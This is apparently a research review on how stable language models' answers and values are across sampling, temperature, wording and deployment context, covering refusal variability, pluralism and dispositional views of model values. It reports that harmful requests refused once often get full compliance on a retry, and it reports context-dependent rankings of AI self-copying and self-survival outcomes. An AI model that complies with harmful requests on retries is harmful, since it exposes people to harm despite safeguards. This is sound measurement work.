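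Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused harmful requests. Each model answered 876 requests 20 times each, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

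These figures pool the four temperatures, so they reflect changes in temperature as well as chance. With five replies at temperature 1 alone, 13–24% of requests changed label, compared with 5–12% at temperature 0. The changes clustered among requests that were not clearly harmful or harmless. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm.

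Some of the label changes came from the judge rather than the models, though nobody knows how many. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for 9 of those requests. Judge error explains at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0, and this check cannot detect errors on replies that differ. A second judge also labelled the replies from two of the models. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the share of requests that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating the difference as judge error, because the filter also removes borderline replies that did vary. A coarser scoring rule, which counts partial answers as refusals, lowers the average share across all four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

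In 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a model with a request, at least one reply complied fully. Larsen estimated the average number of attempts a user would need to get compliance in each of these cases, and the median was two. So in about half of them, the model complied at least half the time, and its most frequent answer would have shown this. In the rest, most replies did not fully comply, so a report of only the most frequent answer would miss that a user could still expect to succeed by asking again.

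### Choices and the probabilities behind them

Recording only a model's most likely answer can also hide or exaggerate a change. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a model choosing between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies. A price cut that raises the probability of Pampers from 49% to 51% changes the more likely choice, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not. Someone who recorded only the more likely brand would see a big effect in the first case and none in the second, even though the second shift is much larger.

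They recommend recording the probabilities instead. In a reply such as "I would choose Pampers", the opening words settle nothing. The first token that identifies the choice is what they call the pivot token. Just before the software draws it, the model has already given a probability to each option, and rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the "model belief" for that run. If $P(j)$ is the probability of option $j$ at the pivot token and $J$ is the set of options, then

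$$b(j)=\frac{P(j)}{\sum_{k\in J}P(k)}$$

("Belief" is a loose name, since the number is the chance that the model will choose the option.)

The words before the pivot token differ from run to run, so $b(j)$ does too. But at temperature 1, its average over many runs equals the rate at which the model chooses $j$. This is because $b(j)$ is the probability of choosing $j$ given the preceding words, and averaging over everything those words could be gives the overall probability.

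By the law of total variance, this time applied to runs of one prompt, the variance of a recorded choice is the variance of $b$ between runs plus the average of $b(1-b)$, which comes from the randomness of the final draw. Recording $b$ instead of the choice improves precision by removing the second term.

Sun and Zhang tested how many runs this saves by asking GPT-4o to choose between the two brands or buy neither. They held Huggies at 30 cents each, priced Pampers at each whole cent from 25 to 40, and ran each price 1,000 times. Averaged over prices, the variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for model belief, so about 96% of the variation in choices came from the draw of the pivot token and 4% from the words before it. They needed 16 runs per price using model belief, and 383 using choices, to estimate GPT-4o's sensitivity to price within 5% of its true value with 95% confidence. For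 an estimate within 10%, they needed 5 and 93.

Much of this saving would disappear with models that reason at length. After a thousand tokens of reasoning, the answer may be nearly certain before the model states it. Then $b$ is close to 0 or 1 on every run, nearly all the variance comes from differences in the reasoning, and the probabilities add little information beyond the choices themselves. Sun and Zhang add that companies may hide the reasoning, and that a model that revises its answer as it writes may have no clear pivot token.

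In the nappy experiment, the probabilities behaved like strengths of preference. GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, chose them about half the time at 34 cents, and generally chose them less often as the price rose further. Listing only the most common answer at each price would show a switch between brands and hide this gradual shift.

But a model can give an answer with high probability without strongly preferring it. A model trained to follow instructions will often give the same answer every time it is asked to name a country in Asia. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) attributes this to training that pushes a model towards whichever output earns the highest reward, and to most of the training tasks having a single right answer. If a model named Japan on 98% of runs, that would not show any attachment to Japan. If it also opposed euthanasia on 98% of runs, the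 same tendency might explain part of that figure. It is safer to compare the model's answers across similar questions in the same format than to treat 98% as evidence of strong conviction.

### When people want the answers to vary

For some purposes a spread of answers is the goal. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group if it is as likely as the group to give each response to a prompt. If 60% of Germans favoured a wealth tax, a model that met this definition for Germans would favour it in 60% of samples. Someone using a model to try out a survey before paying real respondents needs the minority answers too, so a model that always gave the majority answer would be useless for this purpose.

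Researchers usually measure this by comparing a model's answer probabilities with survey results. Sorensen and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. On questions about global issues, the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and the American public rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. For Llama 2 13B, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance grew in nearly all their comparisons, though GPT-3 moved closer to people on a personality questionnaire. The training also made the models' answers less varied. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

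Sorensen and colleagues do not want models to match a population's distribution of answers in every setting. In customer support, for example, a company needs its model to behave predictably. Matching a population also means voicing its harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and a general assistant has no obvious population to match. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation is good depends on the task, and that one question can call for both variety and uniformity. A person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get a range of possible treatments, but the advice on dangerous doses should be the same every time.

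A distribution of answers is also a problem for anyone who asks only once. A woman deciding whether to withdraw her mother's life support would get one opinion, drawn at random, with no sign that another run might have given the opposite answer. She would be better served by what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, in which a single reply sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Lake and colleagues that alignment should move from distributional pluralism towards Overton pluralism. A model that gave the same balanced overview on every run would show each user more points of view, despite having no within-prompt variance.

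Pluralism is a standard for what a model should output, and meeting it doesn't show that the distribution is the model's own value. If a model reproduces German opinion on a wealth tax, the 60% may describe only Germans. The argument from millions of users doesn't depend on this, because the 5% of users who get bad advice get it whatever the model values. But anyone who calls the split a value has to explain what that value consists of.

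### What a 70–30 split could mean

Suppose a model says in 70% of samples that assisted dying should be legal. It may have a single preference for legalisation that noise sometimes overrides. It may be indifferent but biased towards the word "yes". Or its answers may come from a mixture of stable characters, of whom 70% are in favour and 30% against.

The bias is the easiest of these to check. If the model also says yes 70% of the time when asked whether assisted dying should be banned, then it leans towards "yes" and not towards legality. Telling noise from a mixture is harder, and economists have faced the same problem with people who choose differently on different days. In a random utility model, as in the Gumbel account of sampling, the person has one ranking and random shocks disturb it. In a random preference model, she has several complete rankings, draws one of them on each occasion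 and follows it exactly. (Some economists use "random utility" for both.)

The two models make different predictions when one option is better in every way. Offered a choice between 10 dollars and 9 dollars, a person with independent Gumbel shocks will occasionally take the 9, because a large enough shock can outweigh any difference. A person with random preferences never will, because all her rankings put more money above less. When the options involve a trade-off, both models can fit the same data. GPT-4o's even split at 34 cents could represent one shopper who is nearly indifferent or many shoppers with firm but different price limits.

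Researchers can look for a mixture by asking a second question in the same run. Suppose the model also says yes 70% of the time when asked whether drug possession should be legal. If independent noise produces each answer, the model will say yes to both questions in 49% of runs (0.7 × 0.7). If 70% of runs come from a permissive character who says yes to both and 30% from a strict one who says no to both, it will say yes to both in 70% of runs.

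| | Yes to both | Yes to one only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Permissive and strict characters | 70% | 0% | 30% |

A result in between would suggest some of each. If 60% of runs gave yes to both questions, the correlation between the answers would be (0.60 − 0.49)/0.21, or about 0.52. But a result of 49% wouldn't rule out a mixture, because the characters might hold their views on them independently. It could fall to 40% if the characters who accepted assisted dying tended to be strict about drugs.

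The researcher has to ask both questions in the same conversation to learn anything from the pairs of answers. If she asks each question in a new conversation, the software makes fresh random draws and the model has no record of the other answer. The two answers are then independent, so she will find about 49% even if each conversation brings out a perfectly consistent character.

But if both questions are asked in one conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second. A model with no characters could answer the first question by chance, with a 70% probability of yes, and then repeat its answer because people in its training text usually stay consistent. It would say yes to both questions 70% of the time, just as the mixture of characters would.

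The researcher cannot separate these explanations by writing in the first answer herself and checking whether the second still follows it. A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text before them, apart from rounding, so the model will respond to a first answer of "yes" in the same way whether the software drew the word or the researcher typed it. Only the text carries over from the first answer to the second, so a character in this sense can only be a pattern in how later text depends on earlier text.

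She can test what kind of pattern it is. She could reverse the second question and ask whether drug possession should remain a crime. A model that just repeats words will tend to answer yes twice, while a model that continues a permissive character will answer yes and then no. Questions with no logical connection would reveal more. If a yes on assisted dying makes a model more permissive about drugs and tax avoidance, the cause must be broader than a tendency to avoid contradicting itself. It is harder to say whether to call that a character or an imitation of one, and the two may predict the same answers.

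Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism one prompt at a time, so a model can satisfy the definition without reproducing how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose the same 70% of a population would say yes to each of two questions. A model that answered the questions separately could match the population on both by saying yes 70% of the time to each. But if a researcher paired the model's answers at random to simulate people, only about 49% of the simulated people would say yes to both.

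Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for this kind of failure at the level of groups. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, and simulated ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives. One method told a small model, phi-3, to answer as a member of the group. The other used versions of a model given extra training on text written by each group. The extra training came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but the instructions did slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions. Neither method matched the human correlations. They calculated the correlations from the average answers of whole groups, so the results don't show whether the answers in a single run fit together.

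### Traits as distributions in people

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people have stable traits, since the same person behaves so differently at different times. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, summarises studies he began publishing in 2001. For a few weeks, participants used electronic organisers to rate their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on five traits such as extraversion. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. Yet a person's average was almost the same from one week to another, with a correlation of around 0.9.

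Fleeson concludes that a personality is best described as a distribution of behaviours, and that people differ reliably in both the average and the spread of their behaviour. On this account, a quiet evening is as much a part of an extravert's personality as a loud one. The distribution view seems to need an account like this, which treats variation as part of the trait and not as measurement error.

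Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave personality questionnaires repeatedly to models and to people. They found that the models' scores varied more than people's and depended heavily on the wording of the items. They propose that a model's personality is distributed and driven by its input, rather than a fixed set of traits.

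The analogy is weaker than it looks. Researchers had to observe people to learn that their weekly averages agree, but the averages of two large batches of a model's answers have to agree if the model, prompt and temperature stay the same, because every sample comes from the same distribution. If the averages differ, as they did when Himmelreich repeated his trolley question nine days later, something in the system has probably changed. Two batches of different prompts would be a fairer comparison with Fleeson's weeks.

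Fleeson also thinks that people's behaviour varies mostly because they adapt to changing situations. In a language model, this is more like changing the prompt than sampling again from the same prompt. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on his theory to simulate people with language models. They divide behaviour into a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise, and treat differences between replies to identical input as noise. Later, in *Whole Trait Theory* (2014), Fleeson and Jayawickreme keep the distribution as the descriptive side of a trait but add an explanatory side, which includes the mechanisms that make people react differently to situations. Fleeson's work gives good support for describing a value as a distribution over situations, but much less for describing it as a distribution over repeated answers to one prompt.

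### Which temperature and which prompt

A model's distribution of answers depends on the temperature, so this view has to treat one temperature as the model's own. The best candidate is 1, because at that setting the software samples from the model's probabilities without rescaling them. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model's initial training encourages it to give each response as often as it appears in the training text. This training fits the unscaled probabilities. The argument for 1 is weaker for an assistant than for a raw text predictor, because later training aims at replies that people prefer and no longer at matching frequencies.

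Another reply is that the choice of temperature hardly matters for one-token answers, because the percentages at different temperatures all reflect the same gap between logits. On this view, changing the temperature changes how often users get each answer, but not the model's underlying preference.

This reply fails when the answer comes after other text, as in the tax-fraud example. Sun and Zhang note that at temperatures other than 1, even the average of the pivot-token probabilities need not match the model's rate of choice at temperature 1. Converting between temperatures would require the probabilities of all the paths the reply could take. In practice, defenders of the distribution view have to attribute the value to a model at a stated temperature. That is awkward for a theory of what the model values, but acceptable for a description of a deployed product, since its users get their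 answers at the temperature the developer chose.

Prompt variation is a bigger problem for this view than sampling randomness. A thousand samples can estimate the probability of a yes on one wording to within about three percentage points, but they don't show what the probability would be on another wording. The distribution view describes the variation within each wording, but most of the variation in GPT-4o's answers to Himmelreich's lever questions was between wordings.

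The view can be extended to cover prompts as well as samples by weighting each prompt by how often users send it. The resulting distribution would describe the answers users receive overall, which may be enough for a company that wants to know how much bad advice its product gives. But if users sent all ten wordings equally often, Model A and Model B would have the same value. Distinguishing them requires a separate distribution for each prompt. Even those ten distributions would not predict Model B's answer to an eleventh wording without some account of what the three wordings that get a no have in common.

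## The view that a model's value is a disposition that depends on context

Model B answers yes to seven wordings of a question and no to the other three. On the third view, the model's value is the pattern that links wordings to answers, and the distribution of answers to any one wording is a single measurement of that pattern. Similarly, a spring's stiffness is the relation between weight and length, and its length under one weight is a single measurement of that relation.

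For a fixed question and temperature, let $c$ be a context, which covers the wording, the task and anything else in the prompt that can vary while the question stays the same. Let $D(c)$ be the model's answer distribution in that context. The other two views describe $D(c)$ in one context or an average over several. The dispositional view identifies the value with the function $D$, including its outputs for contexts in which nobody has asked the question.

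Suppose 95% of the school essays sampled from a model include the claim that lying to protect a friend is wrong, compared with 60% of the forum posts. On this view, both percentages describe the model's value, and neither is a distortion of a single true percentage. A report of that value would give both percentages and their contexts.

### Beliefs and desires as dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Many philosophers think that beliefs and desires are dispositions of this kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, summarise an influential version by Robert Stalnaker. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's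 other beliefs were true.

Because each definition refers to the other, no single action reveals a desire. A woman who wants coffee turns left or right depending on where she thinks the café is. Her behaviour changes with her circumstances while her desire stays the same, so a change in behaviour is not in itself evidence against a stable desire.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to software agents in a simulated town that each combine a language model with a written memory. The designers gave one agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked them what activities they would like, and the plans developed gradually. The goal is almost all that connects those conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on theories like Stalnaker's, such agents have beliefs and desires.

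Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, as well as dispositions to behave in certain ways, as part of what a belief is. He treats a being with only some of the right dispositions as a borderline case of a believer. If values work the same way, a model that condemns lying in every essay but deceives customers when working as a sales agent might be a borderline case of valuing honesty.

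A language model that only answers questions is a harder case than the party planner, because it may not be clear what its answers have in common. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models' outputs are stable enough that goals are the best explanation for them. They think instability across prompts may be the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires, and they offer two replies without settling on either.

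One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. A model playing chess in one conversation tries to win, but it has no such goal when writing poetry in another. On this view, the function $D$ describes which agent each context produces, and it is doubtful that the model as a whole values anything.

The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different answers, and that the model sometimes gives answers it does not believe. In that case the function has a simple explanation, but the model's value is pleasing the user, not the view of lying given in its answers. If this is right, the answers should change when the prompt contains hints about what the user wants to hear, and otherwise stay the same.

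### If-then profiles in people

In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) offered a psychological theory with a similar structure to explain how personality can be stable when behaviour varies so much between situations. They proposed that people differ in which thoughts, feelings and goals come to mind easily, and in how these connect with one another and with features of the situation. In their theory, these differences give each person a set of if-then patterns, so that she tends to do one thing in one kind of situation and something else in another.

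Two managers can lose their tempers equally often and still have different personalities. One snaps at junior staff who make mistakes but stays calm when her boss criticises her, while the other is patient with junior staff and snaps at his boss. Their averages are the same, and so are their distributions of behaviour, because a distribution in Fleeson's sense records how often each manager snaps but not at whom.

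Mischel, Shoda and Mendoza-Denton (2002) observe in *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* that researchers had long treated situations as noise or error and averaged a person's behaviour across them. Researchers who average a model's answers over many prompts treat prompts the same way, and they would miss differences in how models' answers change with the prompt.

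There is good evidence that people do have such patterns. Two studies reported in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* examined links between how people perceived a situation and how they behaved in it. Allowing a link to differ from person to person improved the fit to the data for 28 of 40 links in the laboratory and all 45 in everyday life. The 12 exceptions concerned adversity, mating and deception, which had little chance to arise in the laboratory's structured video calls between people of the same sex. *Dynamic Personality Science* describes another such pattern, in which people differ fairly stably in how much more conscientious they become as a task becomes more demanding.

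### One question in five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea on language models for *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, published in June 2026. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) made more than 1.2 million choices between two options. The researchers presented every choice in five deployment contexts: while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and as a bare question, which they called the neutral context.

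In the four writing tasks, a line such as "You are writing a reddit post" came before the question, and a line after the question told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before naming its choice, and the instructions did not allow ties or refusals. Trhlik and colleagues avoided personas because a persona tells the model to be someone else.

The first experiment asked models to compare 15 countries, two at a time, on six questions. Four were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy, have answers one can look up. Each model compared all 105 pairs of countries on each question in each context, 20 times in each order.

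To test whether context mattered, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, for a total of 300 comparisons. They found a significant difference in 111 of them (37%), whereas chance alone would produce about 15. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

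A significant cell can reflect a small change. Six of Claude's ten cells for life expectancy were significant. But the paper's detailed tables show that, excluding inconsistent answers, Claude chose the same country every time for 104 of the 105 pairs across all five contexts, which included essays and vlogs. Its choice varied only for Saudi Arabia and the United States, which have similar life expectancies, so all six significant results must come from that pair.

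On the matters of taste, a country's place in Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of 15 countries differed between contexts by 1.03 places on average and by six at most. The effect is real, but the rankings still had an average correlation of 0.92.

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how far each model favoured the Global North (seven of the countries, including France and Japan) over the Global South (the other eight). They subtracted the average rank of the Northern countries from that of the Southern ones, which gives a largest possible gap of 7.5 places. All five models leaned further North than their own average in the neutral context and further South in the vlog. On matters of taste, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned South overall. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini by Kerche and colleagues had reported a bias towards the North and described it as a built-in feature of such systems.

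Trhlik and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with slightly different instructions, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. The profile was much the same.

| Context | Lean towards the North, original wording | Lean towards the North, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
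| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

These figures are for the matters of taste. The vlog stands out under both wordings, while the other four contexts are close together and the top two trade places. This is what an if-then profile should look like: a difference between situations that appears again when someone measures it a second time. (On the factual questions, the gap under the original wording was 7.5 in every context.)

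However, if every model leans South in a vlog, the pattern reflects vlogs, or the training text that resembles them, more than any one model. The two managers differ because their profiles differ. The equivalent difference between models is the variation that remains after removing each model's overall average and each context's overall effect.

A smaller experiment in the same paper estimated that part. Nine models wrote 2,500 texts each, and software scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. Differences between models accounted for about 40% of the variance in average scores, differences between contexts for another 40%, and combinations of model and context for the remaining 20%. The total variance was small, however, and the median score was only 0.3 percentage points from that of a reference text on the same topic.

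### Rankings of outcomes

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues tested the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that models have coherent utilities. They chose 50 outcomes, mostly about money, human lives, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival, or world events such as a nuclear war. In each context, they had each model compare every pair of outcomes 10 times in each order, and they fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities.

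The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. Yet 60.8% of outcomes across the five models changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and 21.9% of all individual comparisons were significant after correcting for the number of tests.

These results are compatible because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Any model that ranks the disasters at the bottom and the cures near the top will have a high overall correlation, however it ranks the outcomes in between. Fourteen of the outcomes are either one death averted or one healthy year of life added in one of seven world regions. Outcomes this similar can easily swap ranks, and this group was one of the least stable.

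Some of the figures for separate groups make small changes look large. The group about the model's own survival has only four outcomes, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, which was Claude's lowest correlation in this group.

Other changes would matter to anyone who relied on the rankings. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself without supervision above averting one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who used a single context could report that Claude puts limits on AI above a human life, or that it doesn't, depending on the context, and the report would be accurate for that context.

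The neutral rankings differed more from the rest than those from any other context except Reddit. Most earlier studies used something like the neutral context and treated the result as the model's real preference. In the neutral country comparisons, the models' written reasoning also stood out as formal, like a school essay, and used more hedging words such as "perhaps" than in any other context. This is unsurprising on the dispositional view, which treats a bare question as one more context. The neutral context may still deserve extra weight in practice, since people do ask models bare questions.

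### Exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues also report that "exchange rates" between outcomes depend on context. They calculated each rate in all five contexts by setting the utility of "no change" to 0 and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. On average across the models, the largest of the five rates for the median pair of outcomes was 2.47 times the smallest. This factor ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between a human life and a sum of money shifted by a factor of about 1.89.

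The paper does not estimate how large this figure would be if context had no effect. It would still be above 1, because five noisy estimates of the same number always differ and the figure is the largest divided by the smallest. If each ratio had an independent random error of about 20%, the largest would typically be 1.6 times the smallest. An error of about 40% would be enough to produce 2.47.

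The real errors are probably smaller than that for most outcomes, since each utility depends on 980 answers per context. But they are likely to be large for outcomes that a model rates as little better or worse than no change, such as owing someone a dollar. Dividing by a utility close to 0 turns a small error into a large one, which may explain why the top 5% of pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more on average.

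Another problem is that the ratio of two utilities depends on the zero point, which here is "no change". Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1. If a context makes "no change" less attractive by one unit and alters nothing else, the utilities become 3 and 2, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, although the model still chooses between the two outcomes as before. Something like this may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which rated the status quo much lower in the Reddit context.

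When Qwen3 30B had to answer without reasoning first, its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Trhlik and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning amplifies the effect of context. It could also mean that reasoning adds noise, which would raise the figure without changing the effect. An error of 14% could account for the whole 1.36. They could separate the two explanations by splitting the answers from one context into random groups and calculating the same ratio between groups. The changes in rank are better established, because their tests allowed for sampling error.

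### Paraphrase and temperature as controls

Trhlik and colleagues argue that context matters far more than wording or temperature. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 cells (37%), paraphrasing the instructions in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%).

With a 5% threshold, about 5% of cells will be false positives when there is no effect. The temperature result is what chance would give. The paraphrase result is also close to chance, because 30 independent tests would produce three or more false positives about 19% of the time. The 22 cells for context are far more than the three or so that chance would give.

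A more sensitive test did find an effect of paraphrase. When Trhlik and colleagues compared the ranks of individual countries and corrected for the number of tests, 8.9% of comparisons between the two wordings were significant, versus 35.6% of comparisons between contexts. Wording had a significant effect about a quarter as often as context did, so it is not quite incidental noise.

The paraphrases also changed the wording very little. Replacing "writing" with "composing" shows that the results don't depend on one verb, but Libert and colleagues found differences of up to 99 points between paraphrases whose wording differed more. Both controls used only one model and the country questions. The paper has no equivalent controls for the 50 outcomes, although Mazeika and colleagues earlier found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed stable across many changes of wording.

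The temperature control compares average choices at two temperatures, so it doesn't measure sampling randomness. Suppose Llama preferred Brazil to Peru in 70% of samples at both temperatures. The test would find no difference, although samples from the same prompt would often differ, as Model A's do. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether context causes more variation than chance does between two runs of one prompt.

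### Whether the view rules anything out

The main objection to the dispositional view is that it may be trivial. At a fixed temperature, and ignoring rounding, a model's weights determine an answer distribution for every possible prompt, so every model has a function $D$, even one whose weights are random numbers. So does a coin, which gives 50–50 in every context. If having a value only means having such a function, no two answers could count as a contradiction, because each would be one more entry in the function.

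Philosophers illustrate this problem with a thermometer. If a thing has beliefs and desires whenever someone can interpret its behaviour that way, then a thermometer might believe that the room is warm and want to report it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Daniel Dennett's reply, which is that talk of beliefs and desires is justified only when it explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or a piece of equipment would. We can explain a thermometer without desires, but it is hard to explain what the party planner does during its day without referring to its goal.

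A defender of the dispositional view can adopt a similar standard, which has two parts. She has to say in advance which changes in the prompt should alter the answer and which should not, and she has to predict answers in contexts she hasn't tested. Let $\varphi(c)$ be the list of features of a context that she thinks matter. Her claim is then that

$$D(c)=f(\varphi(c))$$

for some function $f$ that she has estimated from other contexts. This can fail in two ways. Two prompts with the same features may get different answers, or a prompt with a new combination of features may get an answer that $f$ did not predict. The claim is empty only if $\varphi(c)$ is the entire prompt. Then no two prompts have the same features, and $f$ gives no prediction for a new one.

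A researcher studying Model B might notice that all three wordings that got a no mention a child, while the other seven don't. The pattern may be real, but she found it after seeing the answers, so it could also be luck. If she had checked 100 unrelated features, each as likely to be present in a wording as absent, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one separated the three wordings from the other seven. Predicting the answers to new wordings is a stronger test, because a feature found by luck would be right only half the time and would get five new wordings right about once in 32 attempts.

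A disposition that predicts a model's choices isn't necessarily a value. In Oh and Demberg's experiment, someone could have predicted nearly all of Llama 2 7B chat's valid choices from the labels (A) and (B) alone, but nobody would say that the model values whichever group is labelled (B). We rule this disposition out because we judge that labels should not matter. Anyone who holds the dispositional view therefore has to decide which features of a prompt are relevant, and measuring $D$ doesn't answer that question.

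By this standard, Trhlik and colleagues' work partly supports the view. They expected deployment context to matter more than wording, and for Llama 3.3 70B it did. The vlog's effect on the country rankings also reappeared with new wording and when the model answered without reasoning. But they did not predict the results for any context before testing it. They suggest that other writing tasks would fall near or between the five they chose, which someone could check with a podcast script or a legal memo.

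Their five contexts also differ in several ways at once. A vlog script is informal, addresses a wide audience and uses the first person, while a school essay is formal and has a single reader. Any of these differences could change the country rankings. A researcher could test them separately, for example by asking for a formal speech in the first person and an informal post in the third. If the first person causes the change, the speech should move a model towards the Global South and the post should not.

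## Whether sampling randomness and prompt variation can be separated

Each of the three views treats sampling randomness differently from prompt variation, so applying any of them requires knowing how much of a model's inconsistency comes from each source. At any one temperature, the law of total variance gives the exact split. But the split changes with the temperature, and the two sources are no longer fully separate when a model reasons in writing before it answers.

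### Four wordings at five temperatures

Suppose users ask a model a yes-or-no question in four wordings, each equally often, and the model answers with a single token. The logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is 1 on the first wording, 0.5 on the second, −0.5 on the third and −1 on the fourth. The softmax turns these differences into the probabilities in the table.

| Temperature | Probability of yes on the four wordings | Within | Between | Total |
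|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62%, 56%, 44%, 38% | 0.241 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73%, 62%, 38%, 27% | 0.216 | 0.034 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 88%, 73%, 27%, 12% | 0.151 | 0.099 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 98%, 88%, 12%, 2% | 0.061 | 0.189 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sampling temperature can change what a researcher concludes about the same network with the same logits. At temperature 1, she would find 86% of the variance within prompts and conclude that the model is mostly noisy, but at 0.25 she would find 75% of it between prompts and conclude that the model is mostly sensitive to wording.

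The total stays at 0.25 because it depends only on the average probability of a yes, which stays at 50%. The gaps in this example are symmetric around zero, so when the temperature falls, any rise in the probability of a yes on one wording is offset by an equal fall on the wording with the opposite gap.

Without that symmetry, the total variance can change with temperature. If we add 1.5 to every gap, yes becomes the more likely answer on all four wordings. At temperature 1 the total is 0.166, of which 0.152 lies within prompts and 0.014 between them. The total falls to 0.033 at temperature 0.25 and to zero at temperature 0, where every wording always gets a yes. Here a lower temperature removes both kinds of variance instead of turning within-prompt variance into between-prompt variance. In general, the between-prompt variance at temperature 0 is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of wordings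 on which yes is the more likely answer. So lowering the temperature turns sampling randomness into prompt sensitivity only on questions where a change of wording can change which answer is more likely.

Other sampling settings also affect the split. Many services use top-p sampling, in which the software draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. Debevc and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.80 when they had Qwen 3 write out answers without its thinking mode. At that temperature, the favoured answer to the first and last wordings in the example has a probability of 81%. This exceeds the threshold, so the software never draws the other answer to those wordings. The between-prompt variance is then 0.140, more than half of the total. Without the threshold, it would be 0.062, about a quarter.

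### The experiment on the Political Compass

Debevc and colleagues measured this shift in real models. They used the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire with 62 propositions and four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places a respondent between −10 and 10 on an economic axis, from left to right, and on a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The test's owners don't publish the scoring rule, so the researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked out the rule from the scores. On 50 sets they had held back, their version was typically off by about 0.003 points.

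They tested eight open models, four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion). For each model and persona, they drew 300 prompt configurations that varied the language (14 in all), the task framing, the instruction wording, and the order and labels of the options. There were up to 134,400 possible combinations, so they used a sampling design that spreads the 300 evenly over the settings of each factor.

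In this part of the study, the researchers gave each model one proposition at a time and read the logits of the four answer labels instead of having it generate text. They applied the softmax to those four logits alone and used the resulting probabilities to calculate the expected value and variance of the position on each axis for every configuration. The average of those variances is the within-prompt part of the variance, which they call response entropy. The variance of the expected positions across configurations is the between-prompt part, which they call prompt sensitivity.

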